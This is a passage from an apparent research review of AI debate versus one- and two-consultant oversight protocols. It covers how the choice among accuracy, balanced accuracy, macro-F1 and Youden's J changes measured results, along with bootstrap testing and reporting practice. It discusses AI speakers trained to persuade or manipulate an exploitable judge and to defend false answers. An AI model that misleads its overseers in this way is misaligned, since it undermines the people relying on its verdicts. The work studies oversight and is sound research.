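The resistance claim is about what each protocol loses as the pressure rises from zero:

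$$A_D(0) - A_D(k) < A_C(0) - A_C(k).$$

On the whitened digits, both protocols name the right class 94.7% of the time when speakers have no selection ability. At full strength, accuracy falls by 22.8 points under consultancy but only 1.7 under two-turn debate, so debate is far more resistant to stronger speakers. But debate's accuracy never rises more than about one point above 94.7% at any strength, so debate adds almost no information beyond what random cells provide.

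The claims also need different controls. To test whether debate gives the judge more information, researchers should equalise tokens, speeches or judge evaluations, as most of the two-consultant experiments do. To test whether debate is harder to exploit, they also have to equalise how strongly speakers are optimised to please the judge, which is more difficult when one protocol needs a lower learning rate. If adding a second consultant closes the gap with debate when speakers are untrained, consultancy has matched debate on information but may still be easier to exploit after training.

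Nobody has yet trained two consultants with opposed answers and two debaters using the same intensive reinforcement learning against an exploitable judge. Arnesen and colleagues came closest, but they used a milder form of training, a judge they had already corrected for gullibility, and consultants trained to win alone.

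## Metrics, statistics and reporting for the two-consultant control

Even with the same speakers, speeches and verdicts, the gap between debate and consultancy can grow, shrink or vanish depending on how researchers turn verdicts into a score. Arnesen and colleagues found that a second consultant closed seven points of a nine-point gap in accuracy. Elasky and colleagues found that one closed 2.1 points of a 14.0-point gap in macro-F1. A point of accuracy is not the same unit as a point of macro-F1.

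### Four scores for one set of verdicts

As before, $p$ is the share of answers that are right, and $a$ and $b$ are the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. Three of the four common scores follow directly:

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{a + (1-b)}{2}$$

$$J = a - b$$

The last is Youden's J, a measure from medical testing. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the two always rank protocols in the same order. Macro-F1 also depends on how often the judge accepts answers overall. If that share is $q = pa + (1-p)b$, then

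$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{p\,a}{p+q} + \frac{(1-p)(1-b)}{2-p-q}.$$

This example again uses a consultant who is right 60.8% of the time. None of the judges below can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

| Judge | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 0.608 | 0.500 | 0.378 | 0 |
| Accepts half at random | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.494 | 0 |
| Rejects every answer | 0.392 | 0.500 | 0.282 | 0 |

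The judge who always agrees has the highest accuracy, while the judge who flips a coin has the highest macro-F1. All three judges tie only on balanced accuracy and J.

Elasky and colleagues used the first row to explain why they preferred macro-F1, saying it showed what happened when Claude Opus 4.5 judged a single consultant. That is an overstatement. The grid was wrong on 39.2% of all puzzles, and Opus accepted a wrong grid on 27.7% of all puzzles. Its macro-F1 was 0.615.

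*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser et al., 2025) argues for using balanced accuracy to choose a model that grades other models. In one example, 8.3% of 1,000 responses break a safety rule. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless responses, while judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. B scores higher on accuracy (0.90 to 0.85) and macro-F1 (0.71 to 0.68), but A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, balanced accuracy identified the best judge for ranking models 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for accuracy.

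Their main argument is algebraic. A judge accepts a share $q = b + Jp$ of a model's answers, so if the model's accuracy $p$ rises by ten points, its measured score $q$ rises by only $10J$ points. Similarly, if the model is trained on verdicts, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, right answers earn on average exactly $J$ more than wrong ones.

*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) points out that maximising J implicitly weights the two kinds of error against each other, in a ratio that changes with $p$. When 73.7% of answers are right, as with the larger Qwen model's programs, maximising J counts each wrongful acceptance 2.8 times as heavily as a wrongful rejection, whereas accuracy counts them equally. An overseer may want neither weighting, which is a good reason to publish $a$ and $b$ themselves.

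### The dispute over macro-F1

In a comment on the 2026 post by Elasky and colleagues, Julian Michael argued that debate could score higher than a lone consultant even if the judge were guessing under both protocols, because a lone consultant makes judges more inclined to agree and macro-F1 rewards balanced verdicts. Michael compared a judge who accepts half of all answers at random with one who accepts 90% at random, and put their scores at 0.5 and 0.18. When half the answers are right, the second judge's macro-F1 is 0.40. The objection is still correct, but the possible distortion is smaller than Michael estimated.

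The researchers conceded that macro-F1 depends on how often a judge accepts programs, and called this a problem with their preprint. One of their two defenses of the result was to calculate what random judges would score with the same acceptance rates as the real judge. For the larger Qwen pairing, the real judge accepted 79.0% of programs under debate and 86.4% under consultancy. Random judges with those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487. The difference in acceptance rates alone would therefore give debate a lead of about one point, far less than the 14.0 points they observed.

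Second, they recalculated debate's lead over single consultancy with other metrics. The table gives it in points.

| Pairing | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, grids | 14.0 | 10.8 | 14.0 |
| Opus, grids | 15.7 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Larger Qwen, code | 14.0 | 7.6 | 14.3 |
| gpt-oss, code | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Smaller Qwen, code | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| Larger Qwen, maths | 15.5 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
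| gpt-oss, maths | 6.4 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Smaller Qwen, maths | 3.4 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

For the larger Qwen pairing on code, debate led by 7.6 points in accuracy (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 9.7) and 14.3 points in balanced accuracy (10.8 to 17.5). Both figures describe the same improvement, which came mainly from the judge accepting fewer wrong programs. Wrong programs were 26.3% of the total, so they have a weight of 26.3% in accuracy, while balanced accuracy gives them a weight of 50%. An improvement confined to them is therefore about 1.9 times as large in balanced accuracy, and 1.9 times 7.6 is 14.4, close to the measured 14.3.

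This answers Michael's objection for the programming problems and the grid puzzles. In the three pairings where the researchers had claimed a lead for debate on these tasks, that lead is significant on every metric. They also cite J as support, but J is balanced accuracy on another scale, so it isn't further evidence.

The objection is stronger in mathematics. With the larger Qwen models, debate's lead in macro-F1 looks as large as on the grid puzzles, but its lead in balanced accuracy is less than half that, and its lead in accuracy is only 2.5 points. One likely reason is that the judge rejected very few wrong answers under consultancy. If a judge accepts every right answer and rejects a share $x$ of the wrong ones, the F1 score for wrong answers is $2x/(1+x)$. When $x$ is near zero, this score rises about twice as fast as $x$, so a small improvement looks large.

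The exchange also does not cover the two-consultant control, for which the researchers published only macro-F1 and accuracy. The choice of metric matters because a second consultant closed 15% of the larger Qwen pairing's gap in macro-F1 (2.1 of 14.0 points) but only about 5% in accuracy (0.4 of 7.6 points).

A judge who simply became more suspicious could score higher on macro-F1 and balanced accuracy without becoming more accurate overall. If, with a second consultant, the judge rejected 7 more of every 100 wrong programs and 2.5 more of every 100 correct ones, accuracy would stay the same, but macro-F1 would rise by about 1.9 points and balanced accuracy by about 2.3. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong program than to reject a correct one.

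### Two verdicts, one verdict or one choice

The protocols also differ in what the judge produces for each question. The judge gives one verdict in proposer-critic debate, two in double consultancy when each consultant argues for its own answer, and a single choice between two answers when opposing sides are assigned.

An invented example with four questions shows how much this can matter. Two consultants each write a solution, and the judge rules on both and says which is better.

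| Question | First solution | Verdict | Second solution | Verdict | Better solution, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Accept | Right | Accept | First |
| 2 | Right | Accept | Wrong | Accept | First |
| 3 | Wrong | Reject | Right | Reject | Second |
| 4 | Wrong | Accept | Wrong | Reject | First |

The judge is right on five of eight verdicts (62.5%), or three of four (75%) if only first solutions count. If a question counts only when both verdicts are right, the score is one in four. If the experiment keeps only questions with exactly one right solution and asks the judge to choose between the two, the judge scores 100%.

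A debate about the first solution would produce one verdict per question, so the fair comparison is with the 75%. Elasky and colleagues instead pooled both consultants' verdicts in their macro-F1 figures, which gave double consultancy twice as many verdicts as the other protocols. This probably didn't bias the result much, because the same model wrote both solutions, so both should be correct equally often on average. But half of the pooled verdicts concern programs that no debate discussed. Scoring only the solution that the protocols share would remove this mismatch.

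Jiang and colleagues used yet another set of answers, scoring one choice on each contested question. Double consultancy led debate by 7.8 points on those questions, but its lead would be smaller over a full benchmark. If contested questions made up a fifth of the benchmark and the two protocols did equally well on the rest, the lead would be 1.6 points.

An overseer may also care more about the final answer than about the verdicts. In the February experiments by Elasky and Nakasako, proposer-critic debate led single consultancy by 18.4 points in answer accuracy on the hardest questions, but consultancy led in verdict accuracy at every level of difficulty. Which protocol looks better on the hardest questions therefore depends on the metric reported.

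The image experiments in *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* show an even wider gap between judge and speaker accuracy. Under the scoring rule that failed when both speakers named the same digit, the judge was right only 58% of the time, but the first speaker named the right digit 93.8% of the time. The researchers treat the speaker's accuracy as the main metric because people would eventually use the speaker's answers. This is reasonable if the protocol is only a training method, but the judge's accuracy matters more if someone will act on the judge's verdicts.

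### Testing the difference that matters

Macro-F1 is not an average over questions, so there is no simple formula for its margin of error. Elasky and colleagues used a paired bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling. For a set of 973 questions, for example, a computer draws 973 at random, allowing repeats. It calculates each protocol's score from all its verdicts on the drawn questions and records the difference. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval.

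Pairing helps because a hard question tends to lower both scores, and much of that shared effect cancels out in the difference between them. Drawing whole questions also keeps the two verdicts of a double consultancy together. If those verdicts had a correlation of 0.5, 1,946 verdicts on 973 questions would give only as much information as about 1,300 independent ones. Drawing them separately would then make the interval too narrow.

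The reported tests can still make the wrong comparison. For the larger Qwen pairing, two consultants did not do significantly better than one ($p = 0.24$), whereas debate did. Neither result tests debate against two consultants. Carro and colleagues' study of human judges has a similar gap. Accuracy changed significantly after a debate but not after a consultancy ($p = 1.0$), but separate before-and-after tests don't show whether the two changes differ significantly from each other.

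For a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect at the usual 5% threshold, the effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error. In the 2026 debate experiments, the researchers used this rule to calculate that they could reliably detect a debate lead of 3.3 points with the gpt-oss pairing and 4.6 with the smaller Qwen pairing. They therefore describe their null results for these pairings as ruling out large leads, not as showing that debate has no effect.

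They did not publish the same calculation for the second consultant, but the confidence interval implies a standard error of about 1.8 points. The experiment could therefore reliably detect only a gain of about five points or more, over a third of the 14.0-point gap. If the true gain is 2.1 points, detecting it reliably would take about 5,700 problems instead of 973. The grid puzzles had only about 120 questions, so even a ten-point gain might go undetected there.

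False positives are also possible. The researchers ran about 30 bootstrap comparisons and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Their finding that a second consultant made the smaller Qwen judge worse has a $p$-value of 0.003. It would remain significant after correction for two tests, but a Bonferroni correction for all 30 would raise the $p$-value to about 0.09.

The comparison that matters is between the score under debate, $S_D$, and the score with two consultants, $S_2$. The best way to estimate $S_D - S_2$ is to bootstrap it directly on shared questions. Without the raw data, one can subtract the published differences from single consultancy, whose score is $S_1$:

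$$S_D - S_2 = (S_D - S_1) - (S_2 - S_1).$$

For the larger Qwen pairing, this gives a debate lead of about 12 points. The rough interval of 7 to 17 given earlier assumed that the errors in the two differences were independent. But both differences contain $S_1$, so any error in estimating $S_1$ cancels when we subtract one from the other. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would narrow to about 8 to 16.

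With the smaller Qwen pairing, the same subtraction puts debate about five points ahead of two consultants, even though debate did not outscore a single consultant. Subtracting the two-consultant score directly from the debate score gives ten points, because single consultancy scored differently in the two sets of runs. This discrepancy is a good reason to run all three protocols together, with the same prompts and questions.

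To show that two consultants are as good as debate, researchers should decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, perhaps three points, and check that the whole confidence interval for $S_D - S_2$ lies within that margin. A non-significant difference is not enough. Arnesen and colleagues report no direct test of debate's two-point lead over double consultancy. If one protocol were right and the other wrong on a fifth of their 433 questions, the margin of error on the difference for one pair of trained models would be about four points either way. Averaging over several saved models would reduce this somewhat. Their data support the claim that the two protocols perform similarly, but probably don't establish equivalence within three points.

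### When the share of the gap means nothing

Many readers will want to know what share of the gap two consultants close:

$$R = \frac{S_2 - S_1}{S_D - S_1}.$$

The share works well when debate has a large, well-measured lead, but not when the lead is near zero. With the smaller Qwen pairing, a second consultant lowered the score by 5.6 points and debate lowered it by 0.2. Dividing the first change by the second gives a share of 2,800%, which looks like a large gain from the second consultant even though the score fell.

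To show how quickly the uncertainty grows, the next table divides the second consultant's measured gain with the larger Qwen models (2.1 points) by the gaps measured with different judges and prompts. Only the first row is close to a real result, because nobody has tested two consultants in the other three settings. The intervals come from Fieller's method, a standard formula for the ratio of two uncertain numbers, and assume the errors in the gain and the gap are independent.

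| Judge and prompt | Gap, with 95% interval | Share closed | 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 15% | −10% to 43% |
| 35B, simpler | 7.3 (4.5 to 10.3) | 29% | −21% to 89% |
| 122B, original | 3.3 (0.8 to 5.8) | 64% | −50% to 350% |
| 122B, simpler | 1.9 (−0.5 to 4.4) | 111% | Unlimited |

If the interval for the gap includes zero, the share has no finite interval. The direct difference $S_D - S_2$ doesn't have this problem because it involves no division.

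### A score for rewarding the truth

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Like Michael, they point out that a judge can score well just by believing a model that picks its own answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the right answer to school maths problems more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right just as often. They also object to assigned consultancy as a benchmark, because showing that debate beats it is much like showing that hearing both sides is better than hearing only one side, which is wrong half the time.

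They propose measuring how much better a speaker does by arguing for the truth. Let $p_T$ be the probability the judge gives the true answer after hearing a speaker defend it, and $p_F$ the probability the judge gives the false answer after hearing a speaker defend that. The agent score difference is

$$\log p_T - \log p_F.$$

If the judge believes a truthful consultant with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. The two probabilities can sum to more than 1 because they come from separate runs.

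The experiments replaced the logarithms with a quadratic score, which avoids infinite values. The score expands to $2(p_T - p_F)$. If the judge answers only yes or no, the average of $p_T - p_F$ is $a - b$, so the average score is $2(a - b)$, or twice Youden's J.

This makes their criticism of accuracy only partly right. They say that accuracy matches their measure in a simultaneous debate but not in consultancy. Under assigned consultancy, however, the average probability that the judge gives the right answer is

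$$\frac{p_T + (1 - p_F)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_T - p_F}{2},$$

which rises and falls exactly with the quadratic version. This supports Michael's defence of the even split. The criticism is much stronger against accuracy under open consultancy.

In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged 100 school maths problems, and some of the stronger speakers had a calculator. $p_T - p_F$, which is half the published score, averaged about 0.70 for debate and 0.62 when the judge had no help. It averaged 0.61 when the judge read a single one-sided speech, and 0.14 to 0.18 when the judge could question a consultant.

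Debate's lead in balanced accuracy depends heavily on which lone speaker is the baseline. It is about 4 points over a single speech and 26 over a consultant who answers questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that talking to the judge makes manipulation easier. The prompts may also have contributed to the difference, because consultants were told that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, while those writing single speeches were told to expect an opponent.

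The researchers' measure extends easily to the two-consultant control, although they did not test it. When the consultants are assigned opposing sides, the judge reads one transcript containing both cases, so the score is equivalent to accuracy, as in a simultaneous debate. When the consultants argue for their own answers, J calculated over the judge's verdicts can serve as the score. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also recommend looking at the worst cases as well as the average, since a single accepted lie could be catastrophic. No two-consultant experiment has reported a worst-case figure.

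### What to report

A study that compares debate with two consultants should report:

- how many verdicts each question produces, which answers they cover, and the scores on the answers that all protocols share;
- the share of answers that are right, and how often the judge accepts right and wrong ones, so that readers can calculate any of the four metrics;
- the judge's score when shown the answers without any speeches;
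- the tokens that speakers and judges write and read under each protocol;
- how many questions the researchers excluded, and how they counted verdicts that their software could not read;
- the direct difference between debate and two consultants, with an interval from resampling whole questions;
- the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect, and any margin for calling the protocols equivalent, chosen in advance;
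- the share of the gap closed, with its interval, but only if debate's lead over one consultant is clearly above zero.
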